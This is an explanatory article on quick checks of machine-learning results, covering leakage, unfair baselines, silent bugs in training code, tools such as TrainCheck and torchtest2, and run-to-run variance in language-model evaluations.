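# Smoke tests and stress tests for machine-learning results: catching leakage, unfair baselines and fragile gains

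## What a machine-learning claim asserts and how a check bears on it

In machine learning, smoke tests and stress tests are low-effort checks of whether the evidence for a reported result is strong enough to support it. Researchers and reviewers run them, sometimes with automated tools. In most of these results, a new method scores higher than an older one on some test. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces this practice to the late 1980s. After years of grand promises about artificial intelligence, the American defence research agency DARPA began to set concrete problems with public training data and to score entries on data the model builders had not used. Outscoring the best existing method is now the main way to justify a new algorithm.

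A quick check can show that such a result lacks support much more easily than it can show that the result is right. Breaking one result into its parts helps show why.

### The parts of a claim

Suppose a team reports that its new program, method A, scores 82% at judging whether patients have pneumonia from 1,000 chest X-rays, and that an existing program, B, scores 79% on the same X-rays. This is a *claim*, a statement that one method scores higher than another by a stated amount on a given test set and metric. B is the *baseline*, the existing or simpler method that the team compares with the new one. The *gain* is the difference between the two scores, here three percentage points, or 30 X-rays.

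The *metric* is the rule that turns answers into a score. Here it is accuracy, the share of correct answers. Papers on medical prediction often report the *AUC* (area under the curve) instead, which is the chance that a program ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The choice of metric matters if, for example, only 50 of the 1,000 patients have pneumonia. A program that gives every X-ray the same low score, and so always answers "no", then has an accuracy of 95% but an AUC of 0.5, the same as guessing.

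Programs of this sort learn from examples with known answers, which the team divides into three sets. The team uses the *training set* to fit the program's parameters, the internal numbers that learning adjusts. It compares different versions of the program on the *validation set* and keeps the best. It uses the *test set* only for the final score. Training also involves chance, for instance in the order of the training examples. The *seed* is the number that starts these random choices, and a different seed gives a different run of the same experiment.

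Picking the best version on the test set gives a misleading score, because the best of many scores is partly luck. In an example from the University of Cambridge's *Dataset splitting*, a researcher's method scores 64% on 100 test items, against 68% for an existing method. The researcher changes a setting and gets 62%, then keeps trying and reaches 77% after eight experiments. However, a score on 100 items typically varies by nearly five points either way. Eight versions with a true accuracy of 68%, no better than the existing method, would produce a best score of about 75% by luck alone if their scores varied independently. People who know the danger can also be misled this way. The University of Edinburgh's *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models* describes Greg Park, a competitor on the contest site Kaggle, who reached second place on a public leaderboard through many small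 adjustments. When the organisers ranked the entries again on a second test set, Park fell below one of the baselines.

### What has to be true

The figures 82% and 79% are the output of a scoring program. Freiesleben and Zezulka express the step from such output to a conclusion as a formula in which a measurement and certain assumptions together imply an inference. The X-ray claim requires five such assumptions.

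1. The code does what the paper describes. If a mistake in the scoring script counts missing answers as correct, 82% is not A's accuracy at all.
2. The result repeats. Anyone who trains A and B again, with other seeds, gets roughly the same gain.
3. The test data were new to both programs. Leakage, the use in building or choosing a model of information that would not be available for genuinely new cases, makes this false.
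4. The team set up B fairly, with the same care over its settings as it gave to A.
5. The gain holds beyond this test set, on X-rays that nobody has yet collected.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. Vadaliya points out in *Nine ways a paper tells you it won’t reproduce* that results with leakage are often repeatable, because a second run of the same code gives the same inflated score. A repeatable experiment can also overstate A's advantage over B because nobody tuned B. Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow a comparison from the measurement theorist Michael Kane, who likened the steps of such an argument to the spans of a bridge. One failed step can undermine the inference even if the rest hold, so it makes sense to test the step that looks weakest.

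The fifth assumption is the most open to interpretation, because "beyond this test set" can mean more X-rays from the same hospital or X-rays from anywhere. For the narrow reading, Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that are together sufficient, namely that the test data are independent of the model, that they are independent random draws from one fixed population, and that there are enough of them. The broad reading needs further evidence. In the best-studied case, Recht and colleagues followed the original recipe to rebuild the test set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Well-known models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their order stayed the same. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, concludes more generally that rankings carry over from one dataset to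 another far better than absolute scores do. On that evidence, "A beats B" deserves more trust than "A scores 82%". A stable ranking doesn't show that the size of the gain carries over, since two models can keep their order while the gap between them shrinks to almost nothing.

Even the order of models is less certain when a score averages over many different tasks, as scores for language models usually do. Oh (2026), in *Position*, took up to twenty leading models from each of ten public leaderboards and compared them in pairs. Oh tested whether the model with the better average also won on more than 60% of the tasks, whether its lead was more than a small fraction of the variation between tasks, and whether it would still lead no matter which fifth of the tasks was removed. Depending on the leaderboard, between 39% and 75% of the pairs failed at least one test. Oh does not treat a failure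 as disqualifying, since the model still has the better average, but the evidence does not support a claim that it is better in any broader sense.

### Smoke tests, stress tests, control runs and replications

The term "smoke test" probably comes from plumbing. From the 1870s, plumbers forced smoke through pipes and watched for where it escaped. Electronics engineers adopted the phrase for switching on a new circuit board for the first time. If smoke rises, they turn off the power and test no further. Software testers apply the same reasoning to programs. Mozilla's *Smoke test* lists basic questions, such as whether the program starts up correctly, and adds that more detailed work is pointless if such basics fail.

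In machine learning, a **smoke test** is a check that takes far less time and computation than the experiment and whose failure shows that something basic is broken. MLOps Community's *Smoke Testing for ML Pipelines* (2025) gives a simple example. The tester invents a tiny table of wines in which those above 12% alcohol have quality 8 and all others have quality 4, trains a model on it, and has the model predict the quality of a wine at 11% and another at 14%. If the predictions are not 4 and 8, something in the chain from data to prediction is faulty. The check takes seconds and can catch a problem such as a missing column, which might otherwise crash an eight-hour training run. Passing it does not show that the model works well on real wines.

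The more valuable smoke tests catch errors that don't crash the run but would have produced a believable number. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an experiment on whether reminding a small coding agent of its earlier findings improved its work. Before the main comparison, the researchers ran small checks on every version of the agent and found three bugs. The system had rejected the file that gave the agent its memory skill, wrong file paths made the memory unavailable, and the agents skipped the step of consulting their notes and wrote none. Without the checks, the "memory" version would have run with nothing in its memory. The final comparison found no measurable difference between agents with and without reminders, and an empty memory would have produced the same result.

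A **stress test** deliberately changes the data or setting to see whether the gain survives. Software engineering also has related tests, and NASA's handbook distinguishes routine levels of testing from tests that probe for weaknesses in design and robustness. For the X-ray claim, one might score A and B on images from a different scanner. If A's lead disappears, the original claim may still be true as worded, because it concerned only those 1,000 X-rays, but there is no longer good reason to read it more broadly.

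A **control run** repeats the whole experiment with the signal removed, so that any apparent effect reveals a flaw. The team could shuffle the diagnoses among the training X-rays, so that the images carry no information about them, and retrain A. Its AUC on the real test set should then be close to 0.5. Control runs are modelled on the placebo in medicine. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, describes the same method in social science, where researchers studying a new law look for its supposed effect in the years before it existed, when the law could not have caused it. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents that analyse data, by comparing an agent's conclusions on real data with its behaviour on noise. Six of 11 datasets failed at least one of two such checks.

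All of these take less work than a **full replication**, in which an independent team repeats the whole experiment with its own code and data to answer the same question. Definitions of replication vary. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) uses "reproducibility" for getting consistent results from the same data and code, and "replicability" for getting consistent results across studies that each gathered their own data. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (2024) distinguishes direct replication, in which the new team varies the implementation but keeps the experimental design, from conceptual replication, in which it also redesigns the experiment. Rerunning the original code is not a replication in either sense, and it would reproduce most of the original mistakes.

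A **significance test** estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one if A and B were equally good. It addresses only that question, although people often treat it as a general certificate of quality. The headline figures for the X-ray claim are not enough to answer it. The usual standard error (the typical size of the chance variation in a score) is the standard deviation of the item results divided by the square root of the number of items, which gives about 1.2 points for A and 1.3 for B. If the programs had read separate sets of 1,000 X-rays, the three-point gap would be about 1.7 times its standard error, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about 9% of the time. But they read the same X-rays, so the result depends on how many X-rays only one of them got right. If A alone was right on 65 and B alone on 35, the gap is three standard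 errors, and chance would produce one at least that large about 0.3% of the time. If the split was 165 to 135, the gap is still 30 X-rays, but chance would produce one at least that large about 8% of the time.

Whether a difference is significant also depends on which accuracy is being compared. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of guidance from the American standards institute, separates accuracy on the fixed questions of a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and shows that two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. Neither measure tests the other assumptions. If some of the test X-rays were also in A's training set, the gap might be highly significant, and a larger test set with the same fault would make it more significant still.

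### What a pass or a failure is worth

A claim is flawed if at least one of its five assumptions is false, and sound otherwise. A check's *detection rate* is the share of flawed claims it flags, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound claims it flags. Researchers can estimate the detection rate by planting known faults in good experiments and measuring what share the check catches, and the false-alarm rate by running the check on experiments without faults.

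Suppose that 300 of every 1,000 claims in some field are flawed, and that 80% of the flawed claims and 10% of the sound ones fail a check. Then among 1,000 claims, 240 flawed ones and 70 sound ones fail, so about 77% of the claims that fail are flawed. Of the 690 claims that pass, 60 are flawed, or about 9%. A failure therefore turns a moderate suspicion into a strong one, but it doesn't prove that a claim is flawed, since nearly a quarter of the claims that fail are sound.

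The same calculation is quicker in odds. Before the check, the odds that a claim is flawed are 3 to 7. A failure multiplies them by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, here 0.8/0.1 = 8. A pass multiplies them by the miss rate divided by the rate at which sound claims pass, here 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. This is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, and its result always depends on the starting odds. If only 5% of claims in the field were flawed, a claim that failed the same check would have only about a 30% chance of being flawed.

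Checks can err in opposite directions, and the two rates show what each kind of check is useful for. The table compares the check above with two others, using the same 30% starting figure and, again, invented rates.

| Check | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Flawed, among claims that fail | Flawed, among claims that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The worked example | 80% | 10% | 77% | 9% |
| Narrow, rarely wrong when it fires | 20% | 1% | 90% | 26% |
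| Strict, hard to pass | 95% | 50% | 45% | 4% |

A typical smoke test resembles the narrow check. Sound code hardly ever fails it, so a failure is close to decisive, while a pass barely changes the starting figure of 30%. Coston's procedure is closer to the strict check. It tests whether an algorithm predicts what it should better than something it should not, such as an applicant's race. An algorithm with this fault is unlikely to pass, so a pass is real evidence that the fault is absent. Unlike a failed smoke test, a failure here is inconclusive, as Coston stresses, because the procedure may miss a difference that exists.

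The same arithmetic applies to significance tests, with a significant result as the alarm and a real difference as the flaw. *The Certainty Bound* (Pollanen, 2026) gives the example of a field in which 10% of tested hypotheses are true. With the conventional 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting a true effect, 64% of significant results reflect true effects. Unlimited data would raise that only to 69%, because more data improve the detection rate but don't change the false-positive rate, which the researcher sets. This limit applies when a reader knows only that a result is significant; a reader who looks at the size of the effect and its uncertainty can learn more from the same experiment.

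The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo calls the underlying idea severity. *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) sets out a version in which a hypothesis passes a severe test only if it would, with high probability, have failed had it been false. If it would probably have passed anyway, the pass does not support it. Severity is thus always relative to a particular way of being false, and a clean result most easily misleads when it is taken to rule out other ways.

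Suppose that 150 of the 300 flawed claims suffer from leakage and the other 150 from an unfairly weak baseline. The check looks only for leakage and catches 80% of those cases. Because it doesn't test baselines, it flags weak-baseline claims and sound claims at the same rate, 10%. The claims that pass are then 30 with leakage, 135 with weak baselines and 630 sound ones. The odds of leakage against soundness have fallen from 150:700 to 30:630, but the odds of a weak baseline against soundness are unchanged, since 150:700 and 135:630 both equal 3:14.

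## Does the training code do what it is meant to do?

The first assumption behind the X-ray claim is that the code does what the paper describes. In most software, a mistake stops the program or gives a plainly wrong answer. But neural networks, the programs behind most current claims, tend to train despite a mistake and perform somewhat worse.

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which multiplies and adds numbers using its own parameters. In each training step, the program runs a small group of examples, called a *batch*, through the layers and computes the *loss*, a number that grows as the predictions get further from the correct answers. It then computes the *gradient*, the rate at which the loss would change with each parameter, and a component called the *optimizer* uses it to adjust the parameters slightly to lower the loss. These adjustments can lower the loss even when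 part of the code is wrong. *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, a 2019 blog post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, gives the example of a team that adds mirror images to its training pictures but forgets to mirror the labels. The network can learn to recognise the mirrored pictures and reverse its answers for them.

Bugs in training code often do about as much damage as the gains that papers report. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2022), in *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs*, planted mistakes in a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes and scores 89.15% when correct. Swapping a sum and an average in the loss formula lowered the score to 87.08%, and computing the loss along the wrong axis of a table lowered it to 86.79%. Neither score looks suspicious. If such a bug were in baseline B but not in method A, A would appear about two points better even if the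 two methods were equally good.

Large projects can have silent errors too. In *Training with Confidence*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied 88 silent errors with known causes and traced 32% to the user's own code, 32% to the training framework, and most of the rest to numerical routines, hardware and compilers. Their main case is BLOOM-176B, a language model that Hugging Face trained in 2022 on 384 GPUs over three and a half months. Some of its layers had copies on several GPUs, and those copies should have stayed identical. A library bug made the program cap large gradients on only the first GPU, so the copies drifted apart. Loss and accuracy looked normal, and the developers found the problem after ten days, while investigating a different one.

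### Four quick checks

Most lists of quick checks derive from Karpathy's post. The quickest check on it is to look at the loss before any training. For classification the usual loss is *cross-entropy*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. An untrained network has not yet learned to favor any class, so with C equally common classes it should give each a probability of about 1/C, for a loss of −ln(1/C) = ln C, or 2.30 for ten classes. For unequal classes, Karpathy advises setting up the last layer so that the first predictions match the class frequencies. If 5% of the training X-rays show pneumonia, the loss should then start at −0.05 ln 0.05 − 0.95 ln 0.95, or about 0.20.

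A program that sums the losses in a batch of 32 instead of averaging them would start at a loss of about 74 rather than 2.30. When Ben Braiek and Khomh planted this kind of bug, the starting loss was the only one of their many checks that flagged a problem. The check also works on a model that has already been trained, if the correct starting loss is known. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault at Amazon in which the loading code swapped the rows and columns of some of a language model's parameter tables. The tables were square, so the swap did not change their shapes. Training started at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, but the loss then fell and the run passed its tests for stable training.

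The starting-loss check can't detect wrong labels, because an untrained network gives every label the same probability. When Ben Braiek and Khomh shuffled the images but not their labels, accuracy on handwritten digits fell to 11%, and the check missed the error. The check can also flag healthy models: Gwardys (2026), in *torchtest2*, found that some from a standard library start at two to six times ln C because of the library's default settings. An odd value is therefore a reason to look further, but it doesn't prove there is a bug.

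A second check is to train the same model on blank inputs, for instance with every pixel set to zero. This model can learn only how common each answer is, so the model trained on real inputs must reach a lower loss to pass. In a sample run from *neural net checklist*, a program that automates Karpathy's list, the loss is 2.74 with real inputs and 3.12 with blank ones. If a preprocessing mistake erases the X-rays before they reach the network, the two losses will be about equal. However, the check would miss a bug that cuts off the bottom half of each X-ray, because the network would still do better than it does with blank inputs. It would also miss a bug that includes the answer in the input, such as one Karpathy mentions, where an indexing mistake gives a text model the word it has to predict.

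The third and best-known check is that the model must be able to memorise one small batch. A network with thousands of parameters can easily store the answers to a handful of examples, and Karpathy suggests using as few as two. If the loss doesn't fall to nearly zero, something is probably broken between the loss and the parameters. One such bug is a gradient with the wrong sign, which makes training raise the loss. All three of Ben Braiek and Khomh's test networks failed to fit a batch when they had this bug.

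But memorising a batch is so easy that a faulty network can often do it too. Gwardys took 103 working models and altered each so that it never used one of its layers. The one-batch test did not detect this in any of them, because the remaining layers could still learn the batch. Gwardys required the loss to fall by only 10% within 100 steps, so a stricter test might have caught a few more bugs.

The test can also mislead people who check only the training loss. Language models generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In training, the program always supplies the correct earlier tokens, but in use the model continues from its own output, where one mistake can lead to others. The usual advice for a memorisation test is to turn off *dropout*, which disables random parts of the network at each training step and so makes memorising harder. An engineer writing in 2026 described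 doing this in two projects. The training loss fell almost to zero, but the text that the models generated unaided stayed noticeably short of perfect. Setting dropout to about 10% recovered most of the missing quality and, oddly, lowered the training loss further.

Two anecdotes without published figures are weak evidence for the dropout setting. There is a stronger case that a memorisation test for a model that generates text should score the generated text, because this follows from the difference between training and use. The engineer also recommends using about 1,000 varied examples instead of two, since a tiny batch rarely includes the very long inputs and odd characters that expose faults in the surrounding code.

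The fourth check is whether changing one example alters the outputs for the others in its batch. A patient's diagnosis, for instance, should not depend on which other X-rays are in the batch. Programs store a batch as a single block of numbers, and a command that rearranges the block wrongly can mix the examples. Karpathy notes that the network will usually still train acceptably, because it learns to ignore data from the other examples. He tests for the fault by checking that the output for one example has a non-zero gradient only with respect to that example's own input. Gwardys uses a simpler method that also works for text, which is to replace the first example with a copy of the second and check whether any of the other outputs change.

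This substitution exposed a bug in timm, a widely used library of image models. One of its models, GCViT, cuts each image into windows and gives every window some information about the whole image. The code stored the windows image by image but assigned the whole-image information by cycling through the images, so windows from one image received information about another. The outputs, whose average size was 0.21, changed by up to 0.01 depending on the other images in the batch. A benchmark score for this model could therefore depend on the batch size. The check does not detect scrambling within a single example. It also raises a false alarm for models that compare the examples in a batch by design, such as CLIP, which matches images with captions.

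### From a list to a program

People forget checks, or skip them when a deadline is close, so researchers have tried to automate them. Ben Braiek and Khomh built *TFCheck* (2019), a library that monitors a training run for known problems. Their later tool, TheDeepChecker, works in three phases. Before training, it examines the data, the starting parameters and the starting loss, and tests whether the model can fit a single batch. It then trains on one batch while monitoring the network's internals, for example whether each update changes the parameters by a sensible proportion (roughly 0.1% to 1%). Finally, it runs ordinary training to look for faults that one batch cannot reveal. For instance, if the program reshuffles images and labels separately after each pass through the data, the loss jumps back up at the start of every pass.

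Ben Braiek and Khomh report that their tool detected planted coding bugs with a precision of 90% (the share of alarms that were relevant) and a recall of 96.4% (the share of expected alarms that occurred). These figures somewhat overstate how well it identifies bugs, because they count general symptoms, such as a slowly falling loss, as correct alarms. The tool raised an alarm specific to the planted bug in 23 of 26 programs (88%). For poor settings rather than coding bugs, precision was 77% and recall 83.3%. On real faulty programs, the tool found the known bug in 7 of 10 from the question site Stack Overflow and 8 of 10 from the code-sharing site GitHub, while a commercial debugger from Amazon found 6 of 10 in each group. Nobody knew how many other bugs those 20 programs contained, so there is no false-alarm rate for them.

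TheDeepChecker's rules came from textbooks and expert advice, and someone has to write each one. Jiang and colleagues built TrainCheck to infer rules from programs that already work. It records which library functions a working program calls and how the model's parameters change. It then proposes rules of five general types, such as "these two values are always equal" or "this call always comes before that one". For each proposed rule, it looks for a condition that separates the cases where the rule held from those where it failed. If it finds none, it drops the rule. It then checks new training runs against the remaining rules.

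TrainCheck can catch a bug like BLOOM's because it searches for the conditions under which a rule holds. The rule that parameters must be identical across GPUs is usually false, because most layers are deliberately split between GPUs. In the healthy run, it held in one case for every 38 in which it failed, so a method that kept only rules with few exceptions would have discarded it. TrainCheck found that the rule always held for layers marked as not split. When Jiang and colleagues recreated the BLOOM bug, this rule triggered an alarm at the third training step, one step after the bug first took effect. The rule came from a healthy run on only two GPUs.

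In a test on 20 real silent errors, TrainCheck detected 18, each within one training step of the fault. Methods that monitor signals such as loss and accuracy together detected two. The two errors that TrainCheck missed, a miscount of steps that made training stop early and a corrupted saved copy of the model, lay outside the data it records. TrainCheck learns its rules from healthy programs, so the result also depends on having suitable ones. For the 18 detectable errors, rules from two closely related programs caught 82% to 91% on average, while rules from five randomly chosen tutorials caught 76%.

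TrainCheck's false-alarm rate on 63 programs without known bugs was below 2% when the rules came from five or six programs. A person still has to sort through false alarms, because each run is checked against many rules. In one real case, where the rules came from a quite different kind of model, TrainCheck reported 100 violations, of which 52 pointed to the bug. Most of the others were easy to dismiss, such as reports that the program never called a function it didn't need.

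### Planting bugs to measure a checker

TrainCheck needs a correct training program for comparison, which a researcher with a new architecture may not have. Gwardys's torchtest2 needs only a model and one batch. It runs 18 checks, including all of Karpathy's except the blank-input test in its original form, and typically takes about a second.

Gwardys planted 17 kinds of bug in healthy models and recorded which tools flagged them. An alarm counted only if the same tool had not also failed the healthy version. In the first round, a monitor that checks 100 steps of training for warning signs raised an alarm on 66% of the faulty models. That fell to 43% once Gwardys excluded models that the monitor had also failed when healthy. Gwardys also planted a dummy bug, a change with no effect that no tool should flag.

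Gwardys had used the first 103 models to improve torchtest2, so they could not provide a fair test of it. The earliest version had passed its own tests but then wrongly or needlessly failed many healthy models, with 21 of the 103 receiving at least one failure. For the main result, Gwardys froze the program and ran it on 191 models from families it had not been run on before. The table shows how often each tool detected some of the planted bugs in those models.

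| Planted bug | torchtest2 | Training monitor | One-batch test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program never uses one layer | 94% | 87% | 0% |
| Optimizer omits the last layer | 94% | 87% | 2% |
| Optimizer's step size is zero | 94% | 87% | 96% |
| Half of the input never arrives | 98% | 9% | 0% |
| Examples mix within the batch | 61% | 2% | 0% |
| Starting parameters ten times too large | 16% | 29% | 0% |
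| All planted bugs, including others | 78% | 48% | 22% |
| Alarm on the healthy model | 6% | 13% | 0% |

Torchtest2 never flagged the dummy bug. Across three runs with different seeds, it flagged 14 of the 191 supposedly healthy models. Gwardys judged eight of these alarms correct, five false and one a side effect of shrinking the model for the test. Three of the correct alarms were for language models that ignore the instruction to skip padding, the filler that makes texts in a batch equally long.

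The 78% figure is for planted bugs, and Gwardys chose which kinds to plant. Most real bugs are of kinds that a test of the model alone can't detect. Only three of nine silent bugs from Stack Overflow were of a detectable kind, as were three of the 18 errors that Jiang and colleagues had made public. The rest lay in places such as the data pipeline, the training loop and the communication between GPUs. Gwardys managed to recreate five of the detectable bugs, and Torchtest2 flagged all five, three of them only with a warning.

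That is five of 27, or 19%, about the same as the narrow check in the earlier table. At that detection rate, a pass would lower a 30% chance of a bug only to about 26%, whereas a detection rate of 78% would lower it to about 9%. The 27 bugs are too few and too far from a random sample to establish the true rate, but they suggest that a pass from a model tester deserves much less weight than the tester's score on planted bugs implies.

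Plumbline, the system that Wen and colleagues built at Amazon, covers more of the code around the model. It compares each stage of training with a reference that the code under test did not produce, such as the official files of a released model or a slower, more precise calculation. Across five language models and three training frameworks, the team found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. Comparisons with a reference were the first to reveal 29 of the silent problems, and full trial runs were the first to reveal one. In one case, the loss did not count the marker that ends a reply, so training never taught the model to stop. In another, rounding erased the updates to 92% of the sampled parameters that should have changed, and the loss looked normal throughout. The method needs a trustworthy reference, which a truly new architecture may lack.

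### Correct code and unfair comparisons

A team has good reason to look for bugs in its own method, since they lower its score, but less reason to look for them in the baseline, where they increase the measured gain. So it makes sense to run the same checks on both programs, and reporting them only for the team's own method is not enough.

Even if both programs pass, the comparison between them may be unfair, because each check examines only one program at a time. If nobody tuned B, its score could be too low even if its code had no bugs. The tools are not designed to detect this. Jiang and colleagues explicitly leave the choice of settings outside TrainCheck's scope, and Ben Braiek and Khomh targeted major faults, which they distinguish from settings that are merely suboptimal. The checks would also miss any test X-rays that were in the training set, because a program that memorised them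 would be working as intended.

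## Does the result repeat?

If the code for A and B is correct, the next question is whether A would win again. Saying that a result repeats can mean that the same code with the same seed gives identical output, that scores stay similar when the seed changes, or that a separate team with its own computers reaches the same conclusion about which method is better.

Identical output, similar scores and the same conclusion don't always occur together. A program can give identical output every time even though ten points of its score come from a lucky random seed. Scores can also vary from run to run while method A beats method B in every rerun. A claim about a gain needs similar scores and the same conclusion, whereas identical output mainly helps in finding bugs. People usually try to get identical output first, though this is surprisingly hard with language models.

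### Why the same prompt gets different answers

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a setting called the *temperature* controls how the program chooses among them. When the temperature is above zero, the program picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, after the temperature has adjusted them. At zero, it always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should always get the same answer.

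Results often don't repeat. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a test in which engineers gave the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

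The underlying cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so they round after each addition, and the total can depend on the order of the additions. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in BF16, a common 16-bit number format that has no value between 1 and about 1.0078. If a program adds 0.0016 and 0.0027 first, and then adds their sum to 1, the result rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 still gives 1.

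When a language model answers a prompt, the order of the additions can change because the batch size changes, meaning the number of users' requests the server processes together. The server does this using small GPU programs called *kernels*. With a large batch, each GPU core can compute whole sums by itself. With a small one, that would leave cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and then combines the parts. The order of the additions, and so the rounding, therefore depends on how busy the server is, although no information passes from one request to another as it did in the GCViT bug. Thinking Machines Lab ruled out a popular alternative explanation, that cores finish at unpredictable moments and add their results as they arrive, since repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same numbers each time.

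A *batch-invariant kernel* adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. To process earlier text, for instance, it splits the text into blocks of a fixed size rather than into a fixed number of blocks. With such kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but a test job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode built on these kernels for SGLang, a program for serving language models. A different GPU or library version can still change the output.

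Most rounding errors are harmless, because a tiny change in probability can't alter which token is chosen when one token has a probability of 99%. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured these changes in four models on NVIDIA and Huawei chips. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 moved noticeably and those near 0 or 1 hardly at all, with similar results for every model and chip. A model is therefore most exposed if it writes long answers and is often undecided between two words. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, tend to do both. In one case from Yuan and colleagues, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, and "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64% in another, so the rest of each answer built on a different word.

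### Twelve ways to run the same model

To see how much this affects scores, Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero in 12 configurations: two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They ran each configuration in BF16, in the more precise 16-bit format FP16, and in the 32-bit format FP32. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points, on AIME'24 (30 problems from an American mathematics competition) and MATH500 (500 problems). The first two models are reasoning models.

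| Model | BF16, AIME'24 | BF16, MATH500 | FP16, AIME'24 | FP16, MATH500 | FP32, AIME'24 | FP32, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 1.04 | 5.74 | 1.12 | 0 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 1.59 | 6.00 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0.94 | 1.30 | 0.34 | 0 | 0.13 |

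FP32 removes nearly all of the variation, but it doubles memory use and running time. The researchers also propose LayerCast, a compromise that stores parameters in 16 bits and calculates in 32. It needs 34% less memory than FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers differed between configurations.

The MATH500 columns show that scores can be similar even when outputs are not identical. For the first model in BF16, over 90% of the answers contained some difference between configurations, but the standard deviation of accuracy was only about one point. It was nine points on AIME'24, which has 30 problems. Much of the large variation in the table comes from using small tests.

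Temperature zero is not always available either. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, notes that Claude 5 Sonnet silently ignores the temperature setting. Anyone who tests such a model has to run it more than once to account for varying answers.

### How far scores move between runs

The fullest study of this variation in mathematical reasoning is by Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. They tested nine open models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, running each 20 times on AIME'24, on MATH500 and on AMC'23 (40 competition problems). Only the seed for sampling the answers changed between runs.

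They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between seeds, with the largest on the two small tests. The lower figure is believable, but the upper one is probably a mistake. If a model answers 30 questions independently, the standard deviation of its score can't exceed 9.1 points, and in the same researchers' later runs no model had one above 9.0 on any test. Fifteen points is more plausible as the gap between a good run and a bad one, which is still larger than most gains that papers report on these tests.

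Hochlehnert and colleagues then ran the same models on five computing clusters. Even after averaging over seeds, AIME'24 scores differed between clusters by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another. If each score averaged ten runs, the study's default, the expected gap from chance alone would be four to five points between the best and worst of five identical clusters. The 8-point gap therefore suggests that hardware affects scores, but the 6-point gap is weak evidence of this.

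They also compared two *evaluation harnesses*, the software that prompts a model, reads its answers and computes the score. One model scored 26.6% with both. Another scored 22.2% with one and 17.7% with the other, but these scores are averages of only three runs, so the difference could plausibly be due to chance.

Coding agents, which take many steps to complete a task, also score differently from run to run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested 12 combinations of three models, two sets of tools and two temperatures, running each ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real software problems. Within a combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the typical standard deviation was 1.5. Setting the temperature to zero didn't help. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the agent's reasoning was identical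 for 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first agent searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole folder and solved the problem.

Averaging over more runs doesn't remove a difference that affects every run in the same direction. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* compared computing set-ups on another agent benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0. The set-up with the most resources scored 6 points higher than the one with the least. If a team runs its own agent on one set-up and copies the baseline's score from a paper that used another, this difference becomes part of the measured gain. Running both methods on the same set-up removes most of the problem and only requires rerunning the baseline.

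### Standard errors on small tests

A short calculation predicts most of this instability. If a model has a true accuracy of p and answers n independent questions, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 30 questions at 30% accuracy, that is √(0.3 × 0.7/30) = 0.084, or 8.4 points. For 500 questions it is 2.0 points.

This figure combines two kinds of chance that *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates. A model may answer the same question differently next time, and another set of questions might have been easier or harder. The two variances (squared standard errors) add up to the total variance. Repeated runs on the same questions reveal only the first kind of chance.

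DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 28.7% on AIME'24 in ten runs by Hochlehnert and colleagues, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. For one run on the test's 30 questions, the binomial formula gives a total standard error of 8.26 points, so the choice of questions contributes √(8.26² − 4.8²), or about 6.7 points. Averaging ten runs reduces the run-to-run error to 4.8/√10, or about 1.5 points, but doesn't reduce the error from the choice of questions.

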